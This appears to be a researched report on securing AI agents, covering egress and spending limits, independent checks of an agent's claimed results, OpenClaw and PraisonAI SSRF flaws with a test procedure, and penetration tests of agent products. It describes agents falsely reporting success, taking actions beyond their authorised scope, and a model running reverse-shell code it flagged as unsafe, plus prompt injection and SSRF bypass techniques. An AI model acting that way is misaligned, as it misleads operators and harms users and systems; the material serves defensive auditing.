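# Network limits, spending limits and independent checks on the work of AI agents

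## What the three controls do and why they sit outside the model

In an AI agent, a program runs a language model in a loop and carries out the model's tool calls. The program is part of an agent platform, which gives agents their tools and credentials and enforces limits on them. Because tools can read files, send mail or move money, a mistake in the model's output can change something outside the conversation. Operators can guard against this with three controls that do not depend on the model behaving well. Network limits restrict which machines an agent can contact, spending limits cap what a call or a whole task may cost, and state checks examine the database, file or service that the task should have changed.

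### The agent loop

A hypothetical agent handles refunds for an online shop. It can fetch web pages, send photographs to a paid image model and issue refunds through the shop's payment service. A customer writes that a $38 kettle arrived cracked and links to a photograph.

The platform assembles a prompt from the shop's instructions, the tool descriptions and the customer's message, and sends it to the model. The text is sent as tokens, which are numbered fragments of words and also the unit of billing. The model then produces either a request for a tool call or a final message, as *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In the kettle case, the model first requests the photograph. The platform fetches it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. In its next response the model requests the image model's verdict, and in the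 one after that, a refund of $38. The last response is a message to the customer, "I have refunded your $38." The loop ends there because the response contains no tool call.

The model only outputs text. The platform acts on that text, for example by opening a connection or calling the payment service, so ordinary code can refuse any action before it happens. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before execution. It also lists what can stop the agent's loop: a satisfied goal, an exhausted budget or a refusal. The platform independently measures only the budget. Unless someone adds a test of whether the goal was met, the platform takes the model's final message as the sign of success.

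### Which machines the agent can reach

Suppose the link in the customer's message leads to an address inside the shop's own network. The fetch tool runs on the shop's server, so the request starts behind the firewall, and the response goes straight into the prompt. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider makes a server send requests to addresses that only the server can reach. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* illustrates the flaw with a web service that fetches images from any address a visitor supplies, which is close to what the refund agent does. Internal services are easy to attack because many servers run local services without any authentication, according to OWASP (2024), a foundation that publishes guidance on software security.

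The metadata address on a rented cloud machine is an especially valuable target because programs can use it to get temporary credentials for the machine's role, as well as facts about the machine, from the cloud provider. AWS's *Retrieve the instance identity document for an EC2 instance* gives the address as 169.254.169.254, a link-local address that only the machine itself can reach. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* warns that services that make web requests on a customer's behalf, such as proxies and some XML processors, could expose those credentials. An agent with a fetch tool also makes such requests, so it carries the same risk.

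Egress is traffic that leaves the environment where the agent runs. An operator can restrict it with a denylist, which blocks only the destinations it names, or an allowlist, which permits only the destinations it names. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026), whose experiment produced SSRF through an agent, recommends blocking traffic by default and allowlisting trusted destinations. This is difficult for the refund agent because customers may keep their photographs anywhere. The shop would have to take uploads into its own storage and permit only that host.

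Names complicate both kinds of list, because people write destinations as names but computers connect to numeric addresses, which they look up in the domain name system (DNS). *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on the server-management system Kubernetes, calls for rules written by name because outside services change their numeric addresses. Such rules depend on the lookup, whose answer can change between the check and the connection. A lookup alone can also carry data out, so NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends confining lookups to designated servers.

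Even a correct address reveals little about a request. *AgentBouncer* (2026) points out that installing a package and stealing data can look identical at the level of the connection, because both are encrypted traffic to some address on port 443. Its design therefore permits connections only to the local machine and to a proxy, an intermediary program that examines the web address, method and contents of each request before forwarding it. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026) checks requests against an ordered list of allow and deny rules and refuses any that match none of them. It returns the refusal immediately with a reason, so the tool fails instead of hanging.

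*AgentBouncer* allows traffic to the local machine on the grounds that it never leaves the development environment and so cannot carry data out. That reason is not sufficient on the shop's server, where an unprotected administration page may be listening locally. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* recommends blocking local addresses unless the operator clearly needs them.

A sandbox is an enclosed environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce it, because an agent platform that inspects tool calls can no longer monitor a program once that program starts another. A sandbox may also be designed to cover only some tools. Bolin writes that Codex applies its sandbox only to its own shell tool and leaves tools from separate servers to enforce their own limits. If the refund agent's fetch tool came from such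 a server, even a flawless sandbox around the shell would not restrict it.

### What a run can cost

Suppose the payment service fails at ten in the evening. The refund call times out after a little over two minutes, the model requests it again, and by six in the morning the model has tried 200 times. Each pass through the loop is one model call, and the model receives the full history every time, as GitHub's *The agent loop* explains for its Copilot agent. Cost therefore grows faster than the number of passes. If the first prompt has P tokens and every pass adds d more, then n passes process nP + dn(n − 1)/2 tokens. The table assumes P = 5,000, d = 500 and an invented price of $3 per million tokens, and leaves out the model's output.

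| Passes | Cost of the last call | Cost of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $0.04 | $0.59 |
| 44 | $0.08 | $2.08 |
| 200 | $0.31 | $32.85 |

Ten times as many passes cost 56 times as much. Providers can slow this growth by reusing computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt. Although this reuse, according to Bolin, makes the work of running the model grow linearly rather than quadratically, it doesn't cap the bill.

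A per-call limit, which caps the cost of one request, would not stop this failure. It guards against a single very expensive request, and a $1 limit would never trigger here. The all-night loop calls for a run budget, which caps total spending on one task, or a cap on the number of passes. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Claude models, offers both, and Anthropic notes that without them the loop runs until the model finishes on its own. The toolkit compares spending with the budget after each response arrives, so the last response can exceed the budget. With a budget of $2, the refund agent would stop after its forty-fourth pass, having spent $2.08. A platform can avoid this overshoot by reserving the most a call could cost before making it.

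An attacker may also want the loop to run. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list running up the victim's bill, or "Denial of Cash", among attackers' goals.

### What the agent reports

On another day the payment service accepts the refund request, queues it, and rejects it an hour later because the customer's card has expired. By then the agent has written "I have refunded your $38." That sentence is a self-report, the agent's own statement of what it did and whether it succeeded. It is also a false completion, a report of success for a task the agent did not accomplish.

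The basic agent loop does not check whether the model's final message is true. In a coding example from Anthropic, the model runs three tests, receives a passing result and ends with a message that all three pass. The message is true, but the loop ends because the response contains no tool call. It would also end if the tests failed and the model falsely reported that they passed.

A state check for the refund agent would use the platform's own credentials to query the payment ledger for a posted refund of $38 against that order. The platform would hold the message to the customer until it found one. Asking the payment service whether it accepted the request would be useless, because that answer already misled the agent.

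### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a limit

A simpler option is to write the limits into the prompt. The shop could tell the model never to open internal addresses, to give up after five attempts and to confirm every refund. How much this helps depends on what causes the failure.

A model can break a rule by mistake, without any attacker involved. It might miscopy an address from a staff note or treat "accepted" as "paid". The same process that was supposed to apply the rule then produces the output that breaks it. The rule may also drop out of the prompt. When a conversation approaches the model's limit on input text, the Agent SDK replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that early instructions may be lost. It advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the SDK adds to every request, which keeps the rules in the prompt but does not enforce them.

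Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. The page with the kettle photograph, for example, might contain a line telling any AI that reads it to open an internal address. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Developers can prevent the older attack because databases can keep commands and data apart. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so David C doubts that anyone will ever be able to prevent prompt injection in the same way. He recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

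Attacks on agents support the same conclusion. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* draws on six months of the company's attacks on agents and describes prompt-based defences as "routinely subverted". NVIDIA gives no success rates, and its own sandbox is among the remedies it suggests. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the previews that an agent generates for web links. In 480 runs, the agent sent data out with a probability of about 0.89, and checks on its output missed 95% of the successful attacks. The agent ran on a small open model, so the success rate may not apply to stronger ones. But with any model, a checker that reads only the final reply will miss data sent out through a tool call.

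A model can also exceed its permissions while pursuing its task. For example, the refund agent fails to find the order on the public site and tries an internal database that nobody asked it to open. The evidence for instructions is strongest for this cause. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey from July 2026, summarises a benchmark of 500 harmless tasks that counted actions nobody had requested. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code took such actions at a rate of 0.0% when a sentence in the prompt stated the authorised scope, and 17.1% without that sentence.

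The effect is large enough to justify writing the sentence, but it is still a rate measured over a sample. For instance, if 500 runs produce no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at 95% confidence, or 60 incidents in 10,000 refunds. A network rule blocks a forbidden address every time, whichever of the causes produced the request.

However, outside controls limit only what they measure. When egress rules stopped NVIDIA's testers from sending secrets over the network, the testers often got the agent to print the secrets in the chat instead. An allowlist also won't block a refund that nobody requested if the agent has permission to issue refunds. Rashidi found no access-control paper that addressed this problem.

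### What an audit can show

An operator who has set these limits still has to check whether they work, and "audit" can refer to several ways of checking. Reading source code can expose flaws in code that no test runs. One study in Rashidi's survey examined 1,899 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to agents, and found conventional vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them. An auditor cannot tell from the code alone how an operator has configured the copy in use.

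In a penetration test, people attack a running system with its owner's permission. A successful attack proves that a flaw can be exploited, but a failed one shows only that this team could not break in during the time it had. At the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin in May 2026, entrants demonstrated flaws in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The organisers accepted only attacks that crossed a security boundary during ordinary use, and excluded tricks that only made the model produce bad text.

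An automated test uses a program in place of attackers, so it can measure how often a defense fails. ShellSieve, a system Rashidi also covers, had a language model propose ways around 1,709 command denylists from GitHub and ran the proposals in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists proved fragile, depending on the class of bypass. These lists block commands rather than network destinations, but either kind of denylist covers only what its author thought of. Similarly, the test finds only the bypasses that its model proposes.

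A configuration test compares the rules in force with the written rules. From inside the refund agent's sandbox, a tester requests one permitted host and one forbidden host and records both outcomes. The tester includes the permitted host because a broken network connection would also make the forbidden request fail. The results apply only to that machine on the day of the test.

### How little research there is on egress

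Auditors of network limits have little published research to draw on. Rashidi sorts 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 on execution security (the safety of the environment in which coding agents act) into 17 categories. The category for network egress control contains only one paper. Rashidi describes even that paper's method as mainly a filter for messages between agents, which converts incoming messages to a fixed format and trims outgoing ones to the detail the task needs.

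The count probably understates the work in this field. Rashidi gave each paper a single category, so a benchmark that tests for unwanted network access appears under another heading, and the survey's search terms include no word for network traffic. Rashidi concedes that categories with one paper may reflect an incomplete search. The corpus lacks the February 2026 study by Lan and colleagues. A survey would also be unlikely to find some practical work, such as the proxy in *Avalon-M1*, which is described in part of an appendix to a paper on reinforcement learning. Products have also been slow to add network limits. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that only some agents had even basic network filtering, such as a list of web addresses that their tools may open.

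## OpenClaw's check on outbound web requests and its repairs

OpenClaw is an open-source agent platform that people run on their own machines. It connects a language model to the shell, the file system, a web browser and about fifteen messaging services, so it regularly fetches web addresses that come from strangers. A piece of code is meant to check first whether an address leads somewhere the agent should not reach. Since January 2026, researchers have found many ways around that check, and the project has published notices describing the flaws and their repairs. An auditor can use these notices to work out what a reliable check has to do.

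### The public record

OpenClaw appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot and took its present name in January 2026. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counts 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. An advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw, the affected versions and usually the repair. Many advisories carry a CVE number, an identifier that vulnerability databases share.

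It is hard to tell how many of the 470 concern outbound requests, because Suwansathit and colleagues sort them by the part of the software they affect. One of their breakdowns, whose totals match a February snapshot of 190 advisories, includes seven ways around the SSRF check. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all 602 advisories published up to 15 May and kept 446 with usable source code for a benchmark. Of those, 20 (about 4.5%) carry the standard label for SSRF. Another 10 carry the label for a check-to-use gap, where something can change after it is checked but before it is used. That label covers files as well as network addresses.

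The figure of 20 is probably too low, because some outbound-request flaws have other labels. For example, one flaw made OpenClaw connect to an address taken from a link and send its access token there. The *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026), an automated list, files it under incorrect transfer of resources.

Vulnerability databases rate severity from 0 to 10 with a formula called CVSS. Versions 3 and 4 are both in use, and the scores below come from version 4 unless stated otherwise.

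### Requests with no check

OpenClaw can send a file by downloading it from a web address and attaching it to a message. Before version 2026.2.2, it would download from any address, according to the security company Miggo (2026). An outsider who could influence the address could make OpenClaw's machine fetch a page from an internal service and send it out as an attachment. The refund agent had the same problem with the kettle photograph, but OpenClaw's attachment feature also provided a way to send the data out.

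The design was safe only if every media address came from a trusted person, but the model and the automatic reply feature could also supply addresses. Aisle's *CVE-2026-28467* gives the flaw a score of 6.3. The repair blocked private, link-local and loopback addresses (a loopback address leads back to the machine itself). It also added redirect handling and tied the connection to the address that had passed the check.

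Suwansathit and colleagues describe another unchecked connection, the one to OpenClaw's gateway, which passes messages between all the other components. A tool call could specify which gateway to connect to, and the client sent its access token while connecting. An attacker who chose the address therefore received the token, even if their server returned nothing useful. The developers fixed this with an allowlist containing the configured port on the local machine and, if the operator has set one, a remote gateway.

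An allowlist suits the gateway because the operator knows every legitimate destination in advance. A general fetch tool has to open pages that nobody listed, so it has to detect and block forbidden addresses instead, and most of the later flaws are failures to detect one.

### Addresses missing from the blocked list

The internet's address plan reserves many ranges for special purposes, including private networks. Before version 2026.2.22, OpenClaw's function for recognising private IPv4 addresses missed several of the other reserved ranges, according to GitLab's *GHSA-4rqq-w8v4-7p47* (2026). It treated every address outside its listed ranges as public, so the web-fetch tool could connect to destinations that its policy should have blocked. OSV's *GHSA-4rqq-w8v4-7p47* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, scores the flaw 6.9.

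A complete list can still fail if the same destination can be written in more than one way. Suwansathit and colleagues report that IPv4 addresses written inside the longer IPv6 format also got past the check. *CVE-2026-53859* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes a blocklist that missed hostnames written with a final dot. A hostname leads to the same machine with or without the dot, but the two spellings don't match in a plain text comparison. INCIBE scores this flaw 6.0, and the developers fixed it in version 2026.5.26.

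A check avoids such mismatches by converting every address and name to one standard form before comparing them. It can also accept only addresses that are valid on the public internet, which avoids a growing list of exceptions.

### Names that change their address

Most links contain a name, so the check has to look the name up before it can test an address. In versions up to 2026.1.26, OpenClaw's web-fetch tool did this, then passed the original name to an ordinary fetch function, which looked it up again. VulDB's *Submit #795224* (2026) identifies the flaw as the time between the security check and the request.

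An attacker who owns a domain controls its name server's answers, so they can return a public address for the first lookup and an internal one for the second. This technique is called DNS rebinding. OpenClaw's check correctly approved the first address, but the connection used the second. OSV's *CVE-2026-6011* (2026) scores the flaw only 2.9, partly because the attack counts as complex to carry out under the scoring formula.

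Address pinning closes the gap by making the program connect to the exact numeric address it checked, without looking the name up again. The program still sends the original name with the request, so the server can select the right site and the program can verify that site's certificate.

GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, describes a further flaw involving host names, this time in how OpenClaw rechecked hosts it treated as trusted. Anyone who could influence the DNS records of a trusted name could point it at the loopback address, and OpenClaw would fetch from a service meant only for the local machine. GCVE rates the flaw as high severity. The developers fixed it in version 2026.8.1, about half a year after the first repairs to the check.

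### Pinning lost behind a proxy

By March 2026 OpenClaw pinned addresses when its web tools fetched untrusted links. However, the pinning was part of one of several components that could open the connection, and OpenClaw chose among them after the check. If the machine's settings specified a proxy, OpenClaw could choose a component that did not pin. The request then went to the proxy, which could reach any internal services accessible from its position in the network. OSV's *CVE-2026-22181* (2026) records this flaw.

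The design relied on each checked request leaving over the connection that the check had pinned, but an ordinary proxy setting bypassed that connection. OSV's *GHSA-8mvx-p2r9-r375* (2026) scores the flaw 6.1. Since version 2026.3.2, OpenClaw has kept the pinned connection for untrusted addresses even when the settings specify a proxy. It uses the proxy only for endpoints that the operator controls, and only if the operator turns on an option marked as dangerous. For people who could not upgrade at once, OSV suggests clearing the proxy settings or disabling web fetch and search wherever untrusted addresses could enter.

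This repair is hard to combine with the advice to send all of an agent's traffic through a filtering proxy, as *AgentBouncer* and *Avalon-M1* do. A direct pinned connection fails on a network whose only exit is a proxy. If the proxy makes its own lookup and connects on the agent's behalf, the proxy also has to test the address, because a test inside the agent platform would again check a different lookup from the one used to connect.

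### Fetches outside the shared code

OpenClaw's add-on for Microsoft Teams downloads message contents and attachments. Some downloads used the platform's shared, checked fetch code, but others used the add-on's own code, so a repair to the shared code could not protect those downloads. OSV's *GHSA-7qf6-h84j-8fq4* (2026) describes this as inconsistent enforcement across redirects and fetches, with a score of 2.3. In version 2026.2.26 the developers moved all these fetches into the shared code, along with the helper functions that add-ons use to build allowlists of hostnames.

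The tracker also lists SSRF flaws in the media downloads of the add-on for Feishu, a workplace messaging service, and in the login code of the add-on for Tlon. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, the dominant pattern across all 470 advisories is that each layer, and often each place in the code that performs an action, enforces trust by itself. Their clearest example is the handling of incoming messages, where developers of separate add-ons independently made the same mistake of identifying senders by names that users can change.

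### The browser tool

A fetch function can make one request and stop, but a browser automatically follows redirects, runs scripts and loads new pages when someone clicks a button. A check on the starting address covers only the first of these connections.

The browser's default policy allowed navigation to private networks, according to OSV's *GHSA-53vx-pmqw-863c* (2026), which scores the flaw 6.9. Version 2026.4.14 fixed this by keeping private access off unless the operator turns it on, according to GCVE's *GHSA-53VX-PMQW-863C* (2026).

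Even the strict policy missed some page loads. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-33678 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) describes a flaw in redirect handling that left private addresses reachable. The flaw scored 6.5 under version 3.1 of the formula, and the developers fixed it in version 2026.4.8. *CVE-2026-43582 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), describes the rebinding problem again. Until version 2026.4.10, the browser's policy check and its network request could get different answers for the same name. Corgea's *OpenClaw* explains that this version also added the missing check for browser sessions that were already open.

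Clicks and other page actions took longer to fix. GitLab's *GHSA-vr5g-mmx7-h897* (2026), published on 9 April, reports that interactions with a page could trigger navigation that skipped the check. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53812* (2026), published on 2 July, describes actions that could still trigger such navigation, after which another browser command could read the page. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.5.18* gives that flaw a score of 4.9 and identifies 2026.5.18 as the first safe version. GitLab's *GHSA-hcm3-8f6r-6xwg* (2026), also published on 2 July, reports that debugging and export functions could reuse a blocked tab that was already open.

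Each repair added the check to one more route. There are many routes because the browser opens its own connections, outside the code that checks and pins ordinary fetches. A more complete repair would send all the browser's traffic through a local proxy that checks and pins every connection, including those that start with a click.

### The same flaws in AutoGPT and PraisonAI

AutoGPT, a platform for building and running agents, had earlier made one of the same mistakes. Its web requests went through code meant to prevent SSRF. That code looked up the hostname, confirmed that it did not lead to a local address, and then passed the original URL to a request function that looked the hostname up again. NVD received the report of this flaw, CVE-2025-31490, in April 2025, nine months before OpenClaw's January version, which had the same double lookup.

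NVD also describes a mistake in how AutoGPT handled redirects. AutoGPT made a new request to each new location instead of letting its request library follow redirects automatically, so the wrapper could check every destination. But the new request carried the old one's login credentials and cookies, even when the redirect led to a different site. A redirect check therefore also has to control what each new request sends. The developers released a fix in version 0.6.1.

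PraisonAI, a platform for teams of agents, checked outbound requests differently in different tools. Its file tool looked up each hostname and tested every address returned. Its web-crawling tool looked up the hostname once and tested the result, but then called a function that looked up the hostname again and followed redirects without further checks. According to Rapid7, version 1.6.58 fixed the crawler.

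PraisonAI's page-scraping tools had a worse flaw until version 1.6.59. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3535* (2026), their check recognised forbidden numeric addresses but never looked up the address behind a hostname. The developers clearly meant to protect the cloud metadata address, since it was on the blocked list, but any hostname that pointed to it passed. An earlier repair made the check recognise more ways of writing numeric addresses but did not add a hostname lookup. The file tool already had the correct lookup, but nobody had copied it to the scraping tools.

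PraisonAI's scraping check also failed open, meaning that it let a request through when the check could not be completed. It tried to read the host as a numeric address, which produced an error for an ordinary name. The code discarded the error and, with no tests left to run, returned "not blocked". OSV scores this flaw 8.5 under version 3 of the formula. OSV's *GHSA-52vj-fvrv-7q82* (2026) scores OpenClaw's double lookup 5.6 under the same version. An attacker could exploit PraisonAI's flaw with an unchanging DNS record, without having to change the answer between two lookups as on OpenClaw.

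### A procedure that closes these flaws

To be sound, a check must guarantee that every connection goes to an address that passed the test. The steps this takes depend on how a connection is made. Suppose the refund agent receives the customer's link to the kettle photograph.

The platform first parses the link to find the host, using the same parser that the request will use, and converts the host to a standard form. Otherwise it could check one host and connect to another. It then looks up the host's addresses. A host can have several, and the connection may use any of them, so the platform tests them all and refuses the request if any is not public. It then pins the connection to one of the tested addresses.

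The photograph's server may answer with a redirect. The platform treats the redirect as a new request and returns to the first step, dropping the customer's or the shop's credentials if the host has changed. A limit on the number of redirects keeps this from going on forever. If any step fails, for example because the name server does not answer, the platform fails closed, which means it refuses the request. The guarantee covers only connections that pass through this code, so every tool has to use it.

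The table lists each step with the flaws it fixes and a test. The auditor needs a domain whose name server they control, a public test page, and a harmless internal target. The target can be a small web server on a private address that returns one fixed sentence and logs every connection. It should log no connections in any of these tests.

| Step | Flaws it closes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the address | OpenClaw's final dots and IPv6 notation | Request the target in each notation that the parser accepts |
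| Look up the name | PraisonAI's scraping tools | Request a name whose only address is the target's |
| Test every address | OpenClaw's missing ranges and trusted hosts | Request a name with one public and one internal address, then repeat with the name on the trusted list |
| Pin the connection | Double lookups in OpenClaw, AutoGPT and PraisonAI, and OpenClaw's proxy flaw | Change the name's answer from public to internal after the first lookup |
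| Repeat for each redirect | OpenClaw's browser and PraisonAI's crawler | Redirect the public test page to the target |
| Refuse on error | PraisonAI's discarded errors | Make the name server return an error |
| Use the same code everywhere | OpenClaw's media and Teams downloads, and PraisonAI's separate checks | Repeat every test through every tool, with and without proxy settings |

### How to read the test results

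The target's log is better evidence of whether a request arrived than the agent's reply, because a tool may withhold the response after the request has reached an internal service. Some services act on a request even if nobody reads the response. The auditor also fetches a permitted public page through each tool, as in any configuration test.

Computers often cache DNS answers, which can hide a second lookup and let a tool pass the pinning test even though it does not pin. The auditor can prevent this by marking the answers as not to be cached. The name server's log then helps to explain the result, but two queries do not prove a double lookup, because many programs request a name's IPv4 and IPv6 addresses separately. A correctly pinned request may reach the public address and succeed instead of being refused.

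An auditor can test the function that classifies addresses by calling it directly with a sample address from each reserved range listed in the registries kept by IANA, the body that coordinates internet numbering. This is easier than placing a target in every special range, and it would have exposed the IPv4 ranges missing from OpenClaw's check without any network traffic.

Kai Aizen, who reported the PraisonAI scraping flaw, showed that a check never looks names up by replacing Python's lookup function with one that always raises an error. When he gave the check an ordinary hostname, it returned "not blocked" and no error appeared, so it had not called the function.

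The test would have missed a name lookup if the check's code had discarded the error or used a different lookup function. The code discarded some kinds of error, so Aizen had his replacement function raise a kind it did not discard. He replaced only Python's main lookup function and, in his report, ruled out the other by reading the source. An auditor can add a control by running the same test on PraisonAI's file tool, which does look names up and so should produce the error.

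Even when all these tests pass, two kinds of traffic remain uncontrolled. The procedure permits any public address, so an agent that has read a secret can still send it to an attacker's public server. It also covers only requests made by the platform's own code, so programs the agent starts through the shell still need a sandbox or network rules.

### What advisory counts measure

The number of advisories a platform receives depends heavily on how many people look for flaws, so OpenClaw's record, though much longer in this report than AutoGPT's or PraisonAI's, does not make it the least safe of the three. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three waves: 73 advisories from a coordinated audit, 150 more in the last twelve days of February, and 247 between March and mid-April as more researchers joined. OpenClaw had gained more than 200,000 stars on GitHub within weeks of being renamed, which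 made it an attractive subject for researchers.

Reporting in general has also grown. Among the advisories that GitHub's staff had reviewed by 23 September 2026, *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) found 10,492 from 2026, compared with between 3,376 and 3,693 from each of the three previous years. OpenClaw had 629 of the 2026 advisories, more than any other project but only 6% of the total.

Databases also count advisories differently. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way of classifying agents, reports that public trackers had at least 100 advisories for OpenClaw within five months of its breakthrough, while security companies using other counting rules reported larger totals. Unreviewed reports are even less reliable. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) examined 358 issues labelled as security issues in OpenClaw's repository and found a concrete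 security concern in only 180.

How a project defines a flaw also affects how many it counts. OpenClaw is meant to serve one user on their own machine, and its advisories treat logged-in operators and installed plugins as trusted. A plugin opening an internal page therefore does not alone count as a flaw. A service shared by many customers would have to treat the same behaviour as a serious flaw.

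Weighting the advisories by severity does not give a conclusive answer, because the scores depend on which formula is used. GitLab's *GHSA-8mvx-p2r9-r375* (2026) gives the version 3 score for the proxy flaw, and the records already named give the other scores.

| OpenClaw flaw | CVSS version 3 | CVSS version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Browser allowed private networks by default | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Pinning lost behind a proxy | 7.6 | 6.1 |
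| Media download with no check | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Final dot in a hostname | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Name looked up twice | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Special address ranges missing | 5.3 | 6.9 |

The missing address ranges score lowest under version 3 and tie for highest under version 4. An operator who repaired flaws in order of score would start with a different one depending on the database.

The advisories describe the double lookup in AutoGPT, in OpenClaw's web-fetch tool, in PraisonAI's crawler and then in OpenClaw's browser. An auditor therefore has good reason to test for it on any platform with a fetch tool and, after one tool is repaired, to repeat the test on all the others. An auditor cannot tell from the advisories whether a particular operator has installed the repair. *ASTELD* reports that more than 15,000 OpenClaw installations were reachable from the internet and open to attack through known flaws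 that let outsiders run code.

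## Penetration tests and automated audits of agent products

Researchers have reported many flaws in OpenClaw, AutoGPT and PraisonAI, partly because anyone can read their source code. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how the authors' team at IBM Research attacked two proprietary agent products in 2025 and found much the same weaknesses, although companies that sell agents usually keep their code private and review it more strictly before release. Other researchers have automated parts of this work with tools that search an agent's code for flaws or try to trigger them.

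### An assistant for GitHub issues

IBM's team first tested an assistant that helps developers fix bugs in GitHub projects, where people report bugs by opening an "issue". When a project's owner puts a special tag on an issue, the assistant copies the project's code to its own server, and one or more agents look for the faulty lines. If the owner has turned on editing, other agents write candidate patches, a model picks one, and the assistant posts it for the owner to review.

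The testers had the application's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a copy of the assistant in an isolated pre-production environment. They assumed that attackers could see only the assistant's output, but judged that a determined attacker could infer similar information without the code. The attackers they considered were an outsider who could only read a project and open issues, and a project owner who could also change its code. The scope covered attacks on projects that the attacker had no right to change and on the servers that ran the assistant.

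The outsider could do both. The assistant compared the error messages in an issue with the code instead of reproducing the bug, and when the two disagreed it often treated the issue as correct, so an invented error report could lead it to propose a harmful patch. The outsider could also hide instructions from the owner, because GitHub displays formatted text while the assistant read the raw text, including parts that the formatting hides. When an attempt failed, the assistant posted detailed feedback, which attackers could use to practise on their own projects.

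Hidden instructions could also make the assistant run commands on its server. The testers used this to open a reverse shell, an outgoing connection through which an outsider controls a machine, and nothing blocked it. The assistant ran in a container, which should isolate a program from the rest of its machine. From inside the container, the testers could reach internal resources, including cloud storage with copies of the projects that used the assistant. An egress allowlist would have blocked the connection to the testers' server, but a check inside a fetch tool, like OpenClaw's, would not have.

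### A platform for building agents

The other product lets customers of an AI service build chatbots from ready-made tools and publish them at a public address. Eykholt and colleagues assumed the attacker was a customer with ordinary access to the design page. They looked for ways the platform gave agents more access than it should, and left out customers who publish a deliberately malicious agent. They do not say whether they also had the platform's code.

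Both the Python interpreter and the builder for custom tools ran code on the platform's servers. When the testers asked for code that would open a reverse shell, the model flagged it as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The tool builder's debugging page ran whatever code the customer supplied, without using the model, so a more cautious model would have made no difference there.

The container had no restrictions on outbound traffic and few on system calls. It held security certificates and references to internal services, which could help an attacker move further into the network. Its storage kept files between sessions, so one customer might read files left by another customer's agent. The company had set few restrictions because it saw the platform as a playground and expected customers to add safeguards before serious use. However, the containers belonged to the company,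 so customers could not fix their network rules or storage.

### Why the developers' defences failed

After the tests, Eykholt and colleagues asked the developers what protections they had put in place beforehand. The developers of the GitHub assistant relied on user approval, reasoning that an owner who tagged an issue was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". Hidden text defeats this defence because the owner cannot see what the agent will read. The owner also consents before the agent has chosen any actions, and a later review of the patch does not cover the commands the agent ran on the server.

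The same developers' terminal tool matched commands against patterns, accepting only listed commands and refusing some of their options. The developers had built the list from commands the assistant often used in benchmark tests, leaving out those they thought dangerous. But at least two of the permitted utilities have lesser-known features that start other programs, so permitting them in effect permitted any command. The tool also skipped the list of forbidden commands once it found a permitted one, so an attacker could append a forbidden command to it.

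Finally, the developers trusted their existing cloud, which had hosted other applications and had monitoring for unusual activity. Those applications offered a fixed set of functions, whereas an agent can write and run new code in response to a stranger's text. The monitoring raised no alarm because the malicious activity came from a trusted internal service. The products also did not always log the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which would have helped investigators reconstruct an attack.

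### Whether agent products have improved

Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw's design and code as of February 2026 to judge progress since 2025. They found several layers of defence, including allowlists for people, plugins and tools, and containers for tool calls. But the main session ran outside the sandbox by default, usually with all the privileges of the person who started it, so an injected instruction could in theory change OpenClaw's settings and turn off its protections. The allowlists applied at several levels with complicated rules of precedence, which made mistakes likely. OpenClaw's developers had also claimed formal verification (mathematical proof that code meets a specification) for several components, but the repository with the proofs was no longer available.

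This review provides little evidence about whether proprietary products have improved. OpenClaw is open source, and the researchers do not report retesting the two original products. They chose OpenClaw because companies often copy or adapt influential open-source agents, so it is a plausible but indirect guide to what companies build.

### AgentLens, which triggers the flaws it reports

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for flaws in an agent's source code and then tries to trigger each one in the running agent. The tool first builds a graph of the code. The nodes are components such as functions, tools and memory, and the edges show which components call each other or pass data. It then uses public vulnerability reports and a scan by Claude Code to mark components that may be weak. It also marks guardrails that could stop an attack, such as input checks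 and requests for approval.

AgentLens then searches the graph for paths from a point where outside text enters, such as a message or an uploaded file, to a dangerous operation, such as running a command. For each path, a language model writes a test input and builds a conversation of up to five turns around it, because an agent may reach some operations only after earlier steps in a task. AgentLens runs the conversation and checks whether it caused a violation the researchers defined in advance. Security experts then review the findings by hand.

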